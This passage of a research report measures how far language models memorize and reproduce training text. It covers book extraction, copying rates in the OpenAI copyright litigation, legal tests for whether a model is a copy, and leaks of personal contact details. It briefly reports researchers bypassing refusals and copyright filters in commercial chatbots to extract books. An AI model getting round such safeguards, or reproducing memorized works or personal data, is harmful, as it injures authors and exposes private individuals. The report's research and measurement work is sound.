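Hayes and colleagues tested whether texts that membership inference identifies as training data can also be extracted. Of the 1,000 texts that their attack ranked as most likely to be training data, 713 were. Yet even the easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of one copy. Morris and colleagues also found cases in which membership inference scored 0.97 while extraction failed every time. On large training sets without duplicates, their models completed training passages no more often than unseen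 ones, so the correct completions were best explained by the models' general ability to predict text.

A signal too weak for ordinary generation to reveal can still be used to steer the output. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri compare the model's probabilities with those of a reference model at every step and choose the token that training seems to have favoured most. With true prefixes of more than 100 tokens, this method recovered some ten-token suffixes that greedy decoding had missed because one or two of the correct tokens did not rank first.

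They also report that about 90% of training sequences are "partially memorized", a category that covers every sequence in which at least one of the ten tokens doesn't rank first, regardless of how many of the others the model could have guessed. OLMo 2 often guessed the next token of unseen Wikipedia passages, so a similar count on unseen text would also include many sequences that look partly memorized.

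## Copying by deployed chatbots

Outsiders usually can't see a commercial chatbot's probabilities, but they can measure copying from what it writes. They can ask it for a text they already have, which shows what it will reproduce for someone who wants a copy. They can also search other people's conversations with it for copied text, which shows how often copying happens in ordinary use.

### Asking for a known book

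*Extracting books from production language models* describes tests of the first kind, run on four commercial systems in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each system the opening sentence or two of a book, asked it to continue the text word for word, then kept asking it to go on. They supplied no more of the book after that, unlike in the coverage test for open-weight models.

A chatbot's version of a long book drifts. It may skip paragraphs, repeat earlier ones or invent scenes, so a simple comparison with the original doesn't work. The researchers therefore used a score called near-verbatim recall:

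near-verbatim recall = (words of the book that appear in long matching passages) ÷ (words in the book)

Software finds these passages by looking for runs of words that occur in both texts in the same order. It joins runs separated by at most two words and discards anything shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and discards any passage with fewer than 100 matching words, not counting the words in the gaps.

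Suppose a system copies 200 words of a 1,000-word story. It produces runs of 60 and 50 words separated by one wrong word, then a run of 90 much later. The first two runs join into a 110-word passage, which counts. The run of 90 is too short to count, so the score is 11% instead of 20%. The score is strict because it relies on length alone to rule out guessing.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request. On the first *Harry Potter* book, Gemini scored 76.8%, its longest near-copy was 9,070 words, and the run cost $2.44. Grok scored 70.3%, its longest near-copy was 6,337 words, and the run cost $8.16. The researchers bypassed safeguards in the other two systems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, whose scores on the same book ranged from 4.0% to 95.8%.

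The request behind Gemini's 76.8% score was not entirely plain. Google's filter against reciting copyrighted text cut off some early runs, and the researchers adjusted their requests and settings before the run that produced that score. They also chose each system's settings to extract as much text as possible, and they mostly report the best run. The scores therefore measure how much a persistent tester can extract. They can't be used to rank the systems by how much they copy, because the settings differed.

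*Harry Potter* is an extreme case here, as it was for Llama. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most of the tests yielded 10% or less of the book. They picked mainly books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, so the percentage for a book chosen at random would probably be even lower. But a low percentage of a long book can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok reproduced is about 3,700 words.

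As a control, the researchers used a novel published in July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four systems. As expected, none of the systems continued its opening correctly, so the test stopped there. This control covers only one book and doesn't show what the score would be on thousands of words of generated text. With a 100-word minimum, false matches in a novel are presumably very rare.

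### Searching users' conversations

Evidence from ordinary use comes mainly from the copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York, where a court has combined the cases brought by news publishers and by authors. In January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order that OpenAI hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had wanted to provide only those that involved the plaintiffs' works, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), but nobody could have used those alone to calculate the rate of copying across all conversations.

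OpenAI's expert searched the sample for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim copies. In its *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), OpenAI asks the judge to decide the news cases without a trial. The memorandum also lists the rates that the publishers' experts found. In a parallel motion against the authors, OpenAI (2026) reports two searches for the 212 books in that case.

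| Who searched, and for what | Copies found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert, news articles | 24 in 20 million conversations | 0.00012% |
| Expert for the *New York Times* and the Daily News papers | | 0.00011% |
| Expert for Ziff Davis | | 0.00002% |
| Expert for the Center for Investigative Reporting | | 0.000008% |
| Expert for *The Intercept* | | 0.000002% |
| OpenAI's expert, books | 14 in 20 million conversations | 0.00007% |
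| The authors' side, books | 31 in 108 million conversations | 0.00003% |

These rates can't all have the same denominator. *The Intercept*'s rate would mean 0.4 copies in 20 million conversations, so its expert must have divided by something larger, perhaps the number of replies. The 20 million conversations contain 95 million replies, and OpenAI's 24 copies are 0.000025% of those. Both sides report tiny rates, but the differences between publishers may mean little.

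The copies are also short. The longest copies from news articles had 29 and 43 words. Of the 14 copies from books, 12 had at most 32 words, and the other two had 67 and 122. Only the 122-word copy would meet the 100-word minimum in the study of whole books.

A rate of 0.00012% is 1,200 copies in a billion conversations. The estimate rests on only 24 cases, so chance alone gives it a 95% interval of about 770 to 1,790 copies. ChatGPT's users have had far more than a billion conversations. In a July 2026 motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) put the number of logs that OpenAI compressed for storage in the tens of billions. At the same rate, ten billion conversations would contain 12,000 copies. OpenAI calls such copying "extremely rare", which is true of any one conversation, but a publisher could say just as accurately that it has happened thousands of times.

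The rate also depends on what people ask for. More than 95% of the *Times* articles in the case were published before OpenAI was founded in 2015, and two thirds before 1981. Few people ask a chatbot for a news story from the 1970s, and OpenAI argues, plausibly, that people don't use ChatGPT to get copies of old articles. A model could therefore have memorized thousands of these stories with almost no sign of it in the logs, so the logs are weak evidence of how much it has memorized.

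The logs describe older systems too. The models at issue run from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, and newer ones may copy more or less.

### Experts who asked for copies

Experts on both sides also prompted OpenAI's models themselves. The publishers' and authors' results below are as OpenAI reports them in its two motions.

| Who prompted | Amount of testing | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert, with prompts about articles | Over 68,000 outputs | 710 random articles | No copies |
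| OpenAI's expert, with prompts designed to force copying | Over 9,400 prompts | 19 articles, one from each outlet | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Publishers' experts | Over 250 million prompts | Articles from the *Times*, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis | Parts of under 2.6% of the articles; on average, under 4.4% of each of those |
| Authors' expert | Over 5.3 million prompts | The authors' books | Longest unbroken copy: 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones* |

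The first result is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if all 68,000 outputs were independent, finding no copies would only show that the true rate of copying is probably below 0.0044%, which is 37 times the rate in the conversation logs. A prompt about an article also contains little or none of the article's wording, so it is a weak test for memorized text.

The two sides can interpret the results of the 250 million prompts very differently. OpenAI emphasises that the publishers' experts extracted very little, even with unreleased models and settings that ChatGPT's users don't have. If the articles are of roughly equal length, the experts extracted at most 2.6% × 4.4%, or about 0.11%, of the text. But PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* puts the number of articles at about 10.8 million, so 2.6% could be as many as 280,000 articles. An average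 of 4.4% could also mean that nearly all of those articles yielded a sentence or two, or that a few were extracted almost whole.

Whether the experts' methods were fair depends on the question they are used to answer. Ordinary user requests are the right test of what ChatGPT gives its users, but a researcher who wants to know what the weights contain has good reason to bypass the chatbot's safeguards and try many prompts.

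The number of failed attempts also matters. The *Times* complaint included striking examples of copied articles. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI asked the court to make the newspaper hand over the prompts and outputs behind them. The request seems reasonable, because a hundred copies would look the same in an exhibit whether they came from a hundred prompts or ten million, but the probability of copying would be very different.

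### The dispute over deleted logs

The publishers, who first asked for 120 million conversations, don't accept the 20 million as a fair sample. The News Plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations after the *Times* sued in December 2023. They argue that the deletions continued even after May 2025, when a Southern District of New York order in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig.* (2025) required the company to preserve its output logs.

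Some of the deleted conversations were in the sample. The publishers say OpenAI replaced about 10% of the sample, half because of deletions and half because of what the company called a processing error. They argue that the final sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web. They also object to the redactions. The first version had 19 billion of them, and the magistrate judge called it "unusable". The second had fewer but still hid some of the publishers' names and web domains, which made the sample harder to search. The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to treat "substantial and systematic" copying as established.

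OpenAI rejects all of this. It accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI believes the publishers are presenting routine practice in a large lawsuit as misconduct. When OpenAI filed its next brief in late October 2026, the court had not ruled on whether to decide the news cases without a trial, according to PayAuthors.

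In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) also cited an estimate by the publishers and their expert, made before they had the sample, that 0.001% to 0.006% of outputs would contain relevant information. OpenAI took this as an admission that almost all the conversations were irrelevant. The estimate is 8 to 50 times the rate of verbatim copies that OpenAI's expert later found. The two figures don't conflict, because a summary of an article can be relevant to the case without copying a sentence.

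Replacing the two million lost conversations could not, on its own, have hidden frequent copying. If copies were ten times as common in the lost conversations as in the rest, the original sample would have contained about 46 copies instead of 24, a rate of 0.00023%. For the rate to reach 0.01%, copies would have to have been more than 800 times as common in the lost conversations as in the rest.

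The other objections are harder to test. The sample could not include conversations that OpenAI had already deleted, including chats that users erased or held in ChatGPT's temporary mode, and people may ask for different things when they expect no record. The redactions could also lower the count, because a search for exact text will miss a copied paragraph if a redacted name interrupts it.

### Copying that nobody asked for

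A search for particular plaintiffs' works misses text copied from other sources. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) looked for text copied from anywhere on the web. They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google 3,696 harmless prompts, such as requests for a travel blog post about Rwanda or a satire about bad coffee. They compared the replies with 10 terabytes of web text and discounted any wording the model could have taken from the prompt.

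On average, 8% to 15% of the text in the replies was in strings of at least 50 characters that appear word for word online. The rates were similar in about 73,000 real conversations between users and older models. But 50 characters is only eight or nine words, about a third the length of the usual 50-token test. Some of the matches were distinctive, but others were stock phrases such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", so the 8% to 15% is not a memorization rate.

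Aerni and colleagues measured human writing in the same way to see how much overlap is normal. They used short stories and explanations from Reddit and film reviews from IMDb, all posted after the models' training data ends. The median human text had no overlap, while the median for models went as high as 7.5%. The average for human film reviews was still over 7%, because some reviewers had plagiarized. Of 135 reviews that were at least 80% identical to web text, 122 were copies of other people's reviews.

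The comparison shows that models reuse wording more than people do, but not why. They might have memorized the passages, or they might tend to use conventional phrases. To better separate these explanations, the team also asked models for news articles about real events from before and after the end of their training data. Overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. Since a model can't have memorized reports of later events, roughly half of the overlap for earlier ones probably comes from stock phrases and older text, and the rest from training on coverage of those events.

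Long matches are better evidence of memorization, and they were much rarer. About 2.5% of replies contained a match of at least 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of at least 1,000. A thousand characters is roughly 170 words, more than any of the copies that OpenAI's expert found in the logs. Yet the rate of one reply in 10,000 is over 80 times the rate of 24 copies in 20 million conversations. The most likely reason is that Aerni and colleagues looked for matches with text from the whole web, including much-copied material such as Wikipedia and computer code. Among the longest matches from nine of the models, six contained code.

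### Refusals, filters and web retrieval

Instructions can change these rates even when the model's weights stay the same. When Aerni and colleagues added an instruction not to reproduce existing text, the average overlap for the Llama 3.1 models fell from about 16% to about 6%. Some models still produced matches of 600 to 700 characters.

OpenAI's motion against the authors describes four ways the company limits copying, which affect the measurements differently. Deduplicating the training data reduces what a model memorizes, as do training methods that avoid repeating examples and limit how closely the model fits their quirks. The other two mainly change what the system outputs. OpenAI trains its models further to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and it filters replies as the system generates them.

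The filter uses a Bloom filter, a compact record that lets software check quickly whether a sequence is on a list. Checking every reply against trillions of words of training data would take too long, so OpenAI listed the sequences that its internal tests had found most likely to appear in outputs. The filter therefore removes copies of the text the models memorized best, so the logs are least informative about those passages. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI also went through *Times* articles and kept those its models were likely enough to reproduce. If that is right, its list would be much better evidence of memorization than the conversation logs.

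Refusals have a similar effect on tests that ask for a known text. The 4.0% for *Harry Potter* came from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. The score therefore depends on when the system refused, and the model may also have memorized later chapters. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that in 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to stop behaving like a chatbot, and it then output training data at 150 times its normal rate.

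To see how the stages combine, suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations, and in one of every 10,000 the user's request would lead the model towards a passage it has memorized.

| Stage | Conversations remaining |
|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000,000,000 |
| The request leads towards a memorized passage | 100,000 |
| The system doesn't refuse (5% of those) | 5,000 |
| The model generates the passage (60%) | 3,000 |
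| The filter misses it (20%) | 600 |

The logs would contain 600 copies, a rate of 0.00006%. Without refusals and the filter, the same weights would produce 60,000 copies. The rate would double if twice as many users made such requests, although the model would have memorized nothing new.

Web retrieval can raise the rate. When a chatbot looks something up, software puts text from web pages into the model's prompt, and the model can copy that text without having memorized it. Rijo points out that a user can't tell whether copied text was retrieved or memorized, and cites a complaint in which the broadcaster CNN accuses Perplexity's Comet browser of reproducing text from a paywalled article. If retrieval added 600 copies to the example above, the rate would rise to 0.00012%, but half of the copies would not be evidence of memorization.

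The publishers' complaint that the sample contains too few web searches therefore matters for measuring how much ChatGPT copies, but hardly matters for measuring what its models have memorized. OpenAI also limits how many words of a reply can come from a single web page, so the rate of copying from retrieved pages depends partly on that limit. A tester who wants to measure what the weights have memorized can switch off web search or exclude conversations that used it. Publication dates also help. If an article was published after the model was trained, any text copied from it must have come from retrieval, the user's prompt, or older text that the article quotes.

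## What a copyright decision needs to know

A court in a copyright case may have to decide whether the model itself is a copy of a work, whether an output infringes, and whether the law excuses the copying a developer did for training. A developer can win on one of these points and lose on another. Opposing sides agree that courts should judge different acts of copying separately. The US government, which sides with OpenAI on training, wants courts to assess fair use for each use individually, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. The authors suing OpenAI ask for much the same in the Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law* (2026).

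### Whether the model is a copy

Under US law, a copy is a material object that holds a work in a form "sufficiently permanent or stable to permit it to be perceived, reproduced" or otherwise communicated. A disk holding a model's weights is a material object, so the dispute is over whether the weights contain the work. If they do, the model is an infringing copy unless a defence applies, even if no user ever sees the text. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model would make another copy, and a court could order the model's destruction.

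Cooper and Grimmelmann hold that memorized text in a model's weights is a copy, even though nobody can locate it. The US Copyright Office took a similar position in 2025. ChatGPT has been compared to a blurry JPEG of the web, and Cooper and Grimmelmann add that some parts of the picture are perfectly sharp. On this view, a court needs to know how much of the work the model has memorized. The chance of generating a passage matters only as evidence of memorization, and it has to be high enough to rule out coincidence.

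In a later article, Cooper and Lemley predict that US courts will apply a stricter standard, finding that a model contains a copy only where someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. (Lemley used to represent the defendants in some of the cases below, but had no clients as of July 2026.) By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B would contain a copy of the first *Harry Potter* book but not of *Sandman Slim*.

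The hard cases are works that appear only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. If a passage appears once in 1,000 attempts, the other 999 outputs were surely not stored in the model beforehand, so it seems odd to say that the matching one was. Lemley and Cooper also give the counterargument that each of the 999 may have had a probability of one in 100 million, far below that of the match. The counterargument seems right about what the model learned, and a comparison with unseen text can confirm it. Lemley and Cooper still think a court would probably find no copy where extraction takes thousands of attempts, because the law requires a stable copy, not just the means of producing one.

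The effort needed to extract a passage depends on the decoding rule. Beam search can often return a passage on every attempt when random sampling would produce it only once in 1,000. Someone running an open-weight model can use beam search, but a chatbot user can't. Reported extraction probabilities also need checking. Lemley and Cooper put those for *Harry Potter* above 95% throughout the book, but in the coverage study only about 43% of the book lay in passages with a probability of at least 50%. Their conclusion about the book still holds because beam search did produce all of it, but a court applying their test should ask for the probability of each passage.

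OpenAI maintains that its models do not store any particular excerpt during pretraining, which only makes small adjustments to their parameters over millions of excerpts. That fairly describes one training step, but small adjustments can add up to a memorized passage. By OpenAI's own account, the authors' expert extracted 1,899 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones* from its models.

If a court found that the model is a copy of a work, the defendant could still win. Lemley and Cooper suggest that courts might dismiss the copy as trivial if users can't in practice extract the work from the model, though this would extend existing law. The copy might also be fair use, for the same reasons as the training.

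### Rulings on the model itself

In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court became the first court to find a copy inside a language model. It ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. Lemley and Cooper report that the court found ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics that had appeared in its outputs. The ruling was under appeal when they wrote in 2026.

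It is sound to infer that a model has stored the lyrics it outputs, as long as neither the prompt nor a web search supplied them. Lyrics are also an easy case, because a whole song fits into one reply and the words of a popular song are on many websites. The result might well be the same under the stricter test that Lemley and Cooper expect in the US, but it is weak evidence about novels.

The same court ruled for GEMA again in the summer of 2026, this time against the AI music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from a branch of the British journalists' union, describes four infringements involving six songs: copying for training in the United States, memorization in the model in Germany, offering the model to the public, and the outputs. The judges heard about research on extracting training data and compared the model to a JPEG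 or MP3 file, which also stores a work imperfectly. They assessed the training under US fair use law and found that it infringed. Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by circumventing download restrictions.

England's High Court reached the opposite result on the model in November 2025, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, holding that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The court noted that the weights do not directly store the pixels of the billions of training images, and that a single image has only a limited effect on them. Lemley and Cooper point out that this court considered a different kind of model and different evidence. The rulings conflict on the law, but both courts could be right about what the models they considered contained.

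US courts have not yet decided whether weights that hold memorized text are a copy. They have mostly rejected the broader claim that a model is an infringing adaptation of everything it trained on. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* called that claim "nonsensical".

The EU's highest court has its first case on generative AI, brought by the Hungarian publisher Like Company against Google. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November by one of the court's advisers, discusses how training involves acts of reproduction and includes a subsection on "the trained model in itself". But Szpunar considers the questions about training hypothetical, since nothing shows that Google trained on the publisher's articles, and warns that some of his views on them are provisional. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule, so it is weak support for either side on whether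 a model is a copy.

### Whether an output infringes

A copyright claim about a particular output does not need a memorization rate, because the court can compare the output with the original. US law covers text that is substantially similar without being identical, so an output can infringe even if it differs too much from the original to pass a memorization test that allows five edits in 50 tokens. Evidence of memorization helps to show that the similarity is not a coincidence, but a chatbot can also copy from a page it has just retrieved without having memorized any of it.

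The *Like Company* case is mainly about retrieval. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) sets out the proposed test. Whether an answer falls under the publisher's reproduction right depends partly on whether the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall. It also depends on whether the answer only reports facts or recognizably reuses the article's wording, so that the reader no longer needs the original. A chatbot would normally infringe the separate right of making the article available to the public if its answers to questions about the article systematically contained recognizable wording from it. The provider would be liable if such use were inherent in its business model, or if it had not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it.

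The word "systematically" does imply a rate, but the denominator should be the number of conversations about the publication. Suppose 2,000 of 20 million conversations are about a certain novel, and two of them contain a copied passage. The rate is 0.00001% of all conversations and 0.1% of those about the novel. The first rate is low mostly because few people ask about the book, so the second better shows how the chatbot handles requests about it.

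A search covering many works has the same problem. OpenAI's expert searched a sample for copies of 212 books and found 14, so at least 198 books had no copy in it. For most of those books, the overall rate doesn't show what the model outputs when a user does ask about them.

### Whether the law excuses training

In the US, the copyright decision depends on fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the work. In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that training language models on books was fair use, but they handled memorization differently.

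In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup assumed that the models had kept compressed copies of the books. The authors who sued did not allege that Claude had given users any infringing text, and the judge wrote that the case would have been different if it had. On this reasoning, the amount stored in the weights mattered less than what reached users. He treated the keeping of pirated books separately, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle those claims.

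In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria had evidence that even prompts designed to force copying produced no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books. Meta won, largely because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of market harm. The 50-word result covers only text that prompts could produce. Cooper and colleagues, who also counted memorized text that users could never realistically obtain, later found almost a third of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs, in Llama 3.1 70B.

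The authors suing OpenAI rely on memorization for only part of their case. The Authors Guild brief, which covers 194 works, accuses OpenAI of building the books' wording, characters and other protected expression into its models, and says that the models reproduce the plaintiffs' text to users. But much of the argument would stand even if the models had memorized nothing, because the authors also say that OpenAI downloaded pirated books, that it could have paid for licences, and that AI-generated books are flooding the market and displacing human writers. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which supports the authors, likewise argues that training is not a transformative use and that a market for training licences already exists.

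OpenAI answers that copyright does not protect against competition from new books that copy nothing. A judge has to settle that as a question of law. A memorization rate, whether zero or high, would neither prove nor refute the authors' argument about the market.

Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, supports neither party but considers the training highly transformative. He argues that transformativeness "is measured by outputs under realistic conditions". He reasons that copying that never communicates the author's original expression to a new audience does not replace the work, and is fair unless it significantly harms the market. This makes ordinary use the main evidence, but what counts as realistic depends on the product. ChatGPT's users get filtered replies, while anyone who downloads Llama can choose the decoding rule and run it without a filter. Even a commercial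 chatbot may reproduce long passages when simply asked, as Grok 3 did with *Harry Potter*.

The Court of Justice of the European Union reports that, in Szpunar's view, an EU exception for text and data mining generally permits training. This is also advice that the judges may reject.

Judge Stein in New York has not yet decided the OpenAI cases. Stein accepted 56 outside briefs on 6 November 2026, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). Sag points out in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that the ruling will be the first anywhere on news publishers' claims about training.

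### Why a corpus average does not help

Suppose an expert reports that a model has memorized 1% of the text of the 194 works in the authors' case. The model might have memorized two of the books in full and nothing from the other 192, which would give two authors strong evidence that the model is a copy of their work and give the rest no evidence. Or it might have memorized 1% of every book, about three pages out of 300, which would give all the authors a weaker claim.

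The average doesn't help with the other decisions either, because it doesn't identify an output to compare with an original or show whether any memorized text reaches users, which is what mattered in *Bartz*.

The *Getty* judgment's remark about the limited effect of a single image shows the risk of reasoning from averages. Lemley and Cooper quote the former head of Stability AI, who said the company had squeezed 2 billion images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, far too little to store a typical picture. Yet researchers have extracted individual training images from Stable Diffusion. As with Llama and whole novels, a model can store a few works almost completely even when the average stored per work is tiny.

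Rights holders sometimes make the opposite mistake. STM, a publishers' association, cites an extraction study in a case against Anthropic as confirmation that works do not disappear in training but "are memorized by the system". Extraction studies show this for some works, but nobody has extracted *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data.

### A measure for one work

The evidence should be about one named work and one named model or product. The tester should first leave out text that the author can't claim, such as copyright notices and quotations. The main result should be the share of the remaining text that the model reproduces nearly word for word, since a changed comma makes no legal difference. The tester should report the length of the longest passage separately, because 5% of a 100,000-word novel could be a 5,000-word chapter or 135 scattered fragments of 37 words.

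A model with high coverage may still be unlikely to reproduce a long stretch of text. Suppose it has a 60% chance of reproducing each 50-token passage when given the true text before it. Coverage would be 100%, but the chance of reproducing ten passages in a row, with the true text supplied only before the first, would be 0.6¹⁰, or about one in 165.

The tester also has to state the query budget and the decoding rule, and report ordinary requests separately from deliberate attempts at extraction. Each test should also run on a matched control, ideally a later book by the same author. If there are two such books, one can set the threshold and the other can check it. The results for an invented novel of 100,000 words might look like this:

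| Test | The novel | Unseen book by the same author |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a higher probability than anything in another unseen book | 30% | 0.1% |
| Share reproduced within 1,000 attempts per passage, given the true text before it | 8% | 0% |
| Share reproduced in one attempt per passage, given the true text before it | 2% | 0% |
| Longest passage that a determined tester obtained from its opening words | 420 words | 12 words |
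| Share reproduced in 10,000 ordinary conversations about the book, with web search off | 0.2% | 0% |
| Longest passage in those conversations | 60 words | 11 words |

(The shares reproduced count near-verbatim passages of at least 50 tokens.)

Cooper and Grimmelmann would say the model contains a copy of about 30,000 words of this novel. Under the test that Lemley and Cooper expect, the safest figure is the 2,000 words that take one attempt to extract, and the 8,000 that take up to 1,000 attempts include some cases they consider hard. Sag would start from the 200 words that reached ordinary users. The largest figure is 150 times the smallest, although the model and the novel are the same, so an expert who reports only one figure has in effect chosen the legal test for the court.

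No figure in the table is a legal threshold. A short passage can infringe if it contains more than a trivial amount of protected expression. A model can also copy characters or a plot without repeating any sentences, and these tests would miss that. To test a claim that a chatbot copies retrieved articles, the tester should repeat the ordinary conversations with web search on.

The main obstacle for outsiders is that the first test needs probabilities that commercial developers don't normally reveal, though a court can order a developer to provide them. The computing time is manageable for a lawsuit. Lemley and Cooper report that testing some 200 books, about 0.1% of Books3, on Llama models took over a year of computing time on a graphics processor, and the authors' case involves about as many books. Testing the whole collection in the same way would take about a thousand years of processor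 time, so a developer can't realistically use this measure to find out in advance which authors' books its model has memorized.

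## What a privacy decision needs to know

A company that trains a model on personal data has to decide whether it can safely release the model, and a regulator may have to decide whether privacy law applies to the model itself. The standard prefix-completion test is little help with either decision. It checks for matches of 50 tokens in a row, while a phone number is perhaps ten tokens long and a diagnosis may be only two. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* gives the example of a training text that contains John Smith's phone number. If a model writes that it called John Smith yesterday and then gives the number, it has disclosed the number even though the sentence matches nothing in the training data.

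The average rate is also a poor guide to privacy risk. Suppose a model will reveal the phone numbers of 100 people from a corpus of a billion passages. A tester who samples a million passages at random has about a 90% chance of missing all 100 people. The tester would then report that the model revealed nothing, even though all 100 people are still exposed. Google's check of Gemma 3 for personal information had this weakness.

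A nearly correct output can also expose private data. If a model gets eight digits of a nine-digit identity number right, someone who can check candidates needs at most 81 more attempts to find the real one, instead of up to a billion. Chen and Shokri tested ten-token endings of training passages on Pythia 6.9B, and in about 19% of them, one or two of the correct tokens were not the model's top prediction. In a single attempt, their decoding method recovered 9% of the endings with one such token, but only 0.2% of those with two. The test texts contained no sensitive data, so the results are only indirect evidence about identity numbers.

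### What the tester knows

The chance of extracting a personal detail depends on what the tester already has. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025), for example, distinguishes an attacker who has the text that precedes a phone number in the training data from one who knows only the owner's name. That text could come from a redacted document, but far more people are likely to know the name.

Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, compared three levels of knowledge using seven models trained on The Pile, which includes emails from the energy company Enron. In each run they sent a model 5,000 prompts, searched the replies for email addresses and phone numbers, and checked these against the Enron data. The table shows how many different real contact details GPT-J, the largest model, produced per run on average.

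| Prompt | What the tester needs to know | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blank email header | What an email looks like | 374 | 76 |
| A phrase such as "please send an email to" | How people introduce contact details | 114 | 59 |
| The first twelve words of a training email | Some of the training text | 413 | 180 |

Knowing real text more than doubled the number of phone numbers recovered but hardly helped with email addresses, probably because a blank header already looks like the start of a training email.

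These counts include anyone whose details the runs recovered. Someone looking for one particular person's details is much less likely to succeed. All 63 runs together, with 315,000 prompts, recovered 2.1% of the email addresses in the Enron data and 4.0% of the phone numbers. The chance of recovery also varied widely between people. The runs recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once in the training data, and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times. An address can occur 50 times just because its owner has it in an email signature and other people quote the owner's messages.

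### True details and lucky guesses

Models readily invent plausible details. With the second type of prompt, GPT-Neo 1.3B wrote an average of 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses per run, and only 27 were real. A tester who counted every string as a leaked address would overstate the leak by a factor of 60.

Checking against the training data removes the invented addresses, but some of the real ones may still be guesses. Makhlouf and colleagues point out that a model can construct a real address from a pattern such as first name, dot, last name. A model can also guess phone numbers, because a company's numbers often share their first six digits. If 2,000 of the 10,000 possible endings are in use, one guess in five will be somebody's number. In the Enron results, the recovery rate was about 1.5% for phone numbers with anywhere from one to five copies, as we might expect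 if many of those hits were guesses. The rate of 26% for numbers with at least 46 copies is much harder to explain by guessing.

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that guessing explains most of the leaks that earlier studies reported. The researchers tested three multilingual models on email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens before each detail, the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, produced 1.08% of the addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. But the prompt usually contained most of the answer. For the phone numbers that the model got right, the longest run of digits already in the prompt covered 85% of the number on average, compared with 18% for those it got wrong. Often the prompt contained a fax number that differed by a digit or two. When the researchers kept only prompts that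 contained less than half of the detail, the success rate fell almost to zero. When the prompt gave only a person's name, the addresses that the models got right were mostly Gmail addresses made from that name, and the models could also guess such addresses for people who were not in the training data.

This is good evidence that many reported leaks are guesses, but the filter may also remove real memorization. Most personal email addresses contain the owner's name, so a prompt that includes the name gives away part of the address whether or not the model has memorized it. The researchers also asked the 13-billion-parameter model for lists of contact details without naming anyone, and it produced 140 email addresses and 2,074 phone numbers that they count as real. They call this negligible because it is about 0.3% of what the model listed. Some of the phone numbers were probably public office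 lines, but someone whose private number was listed has no reason to care how many invented numbers appeared with it.

A better way to account for guessing is to give the same prompts to a model that was not trained on the records and count how many details it gets right.

### Models trained on patient records

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, made this comparison with German hospital records. They fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans from discharge summaries. Only the summaries contained people's names. The researchers then gave each model the 50 tokens before a name and checked whether it produced the name. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 1B, with the number of different names in parentheses.

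| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy attempt | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| 32 random attempts per prompt | 82 (37) | 71 (46) |
| One greedy attempt, with the first letter of the name supplied | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |

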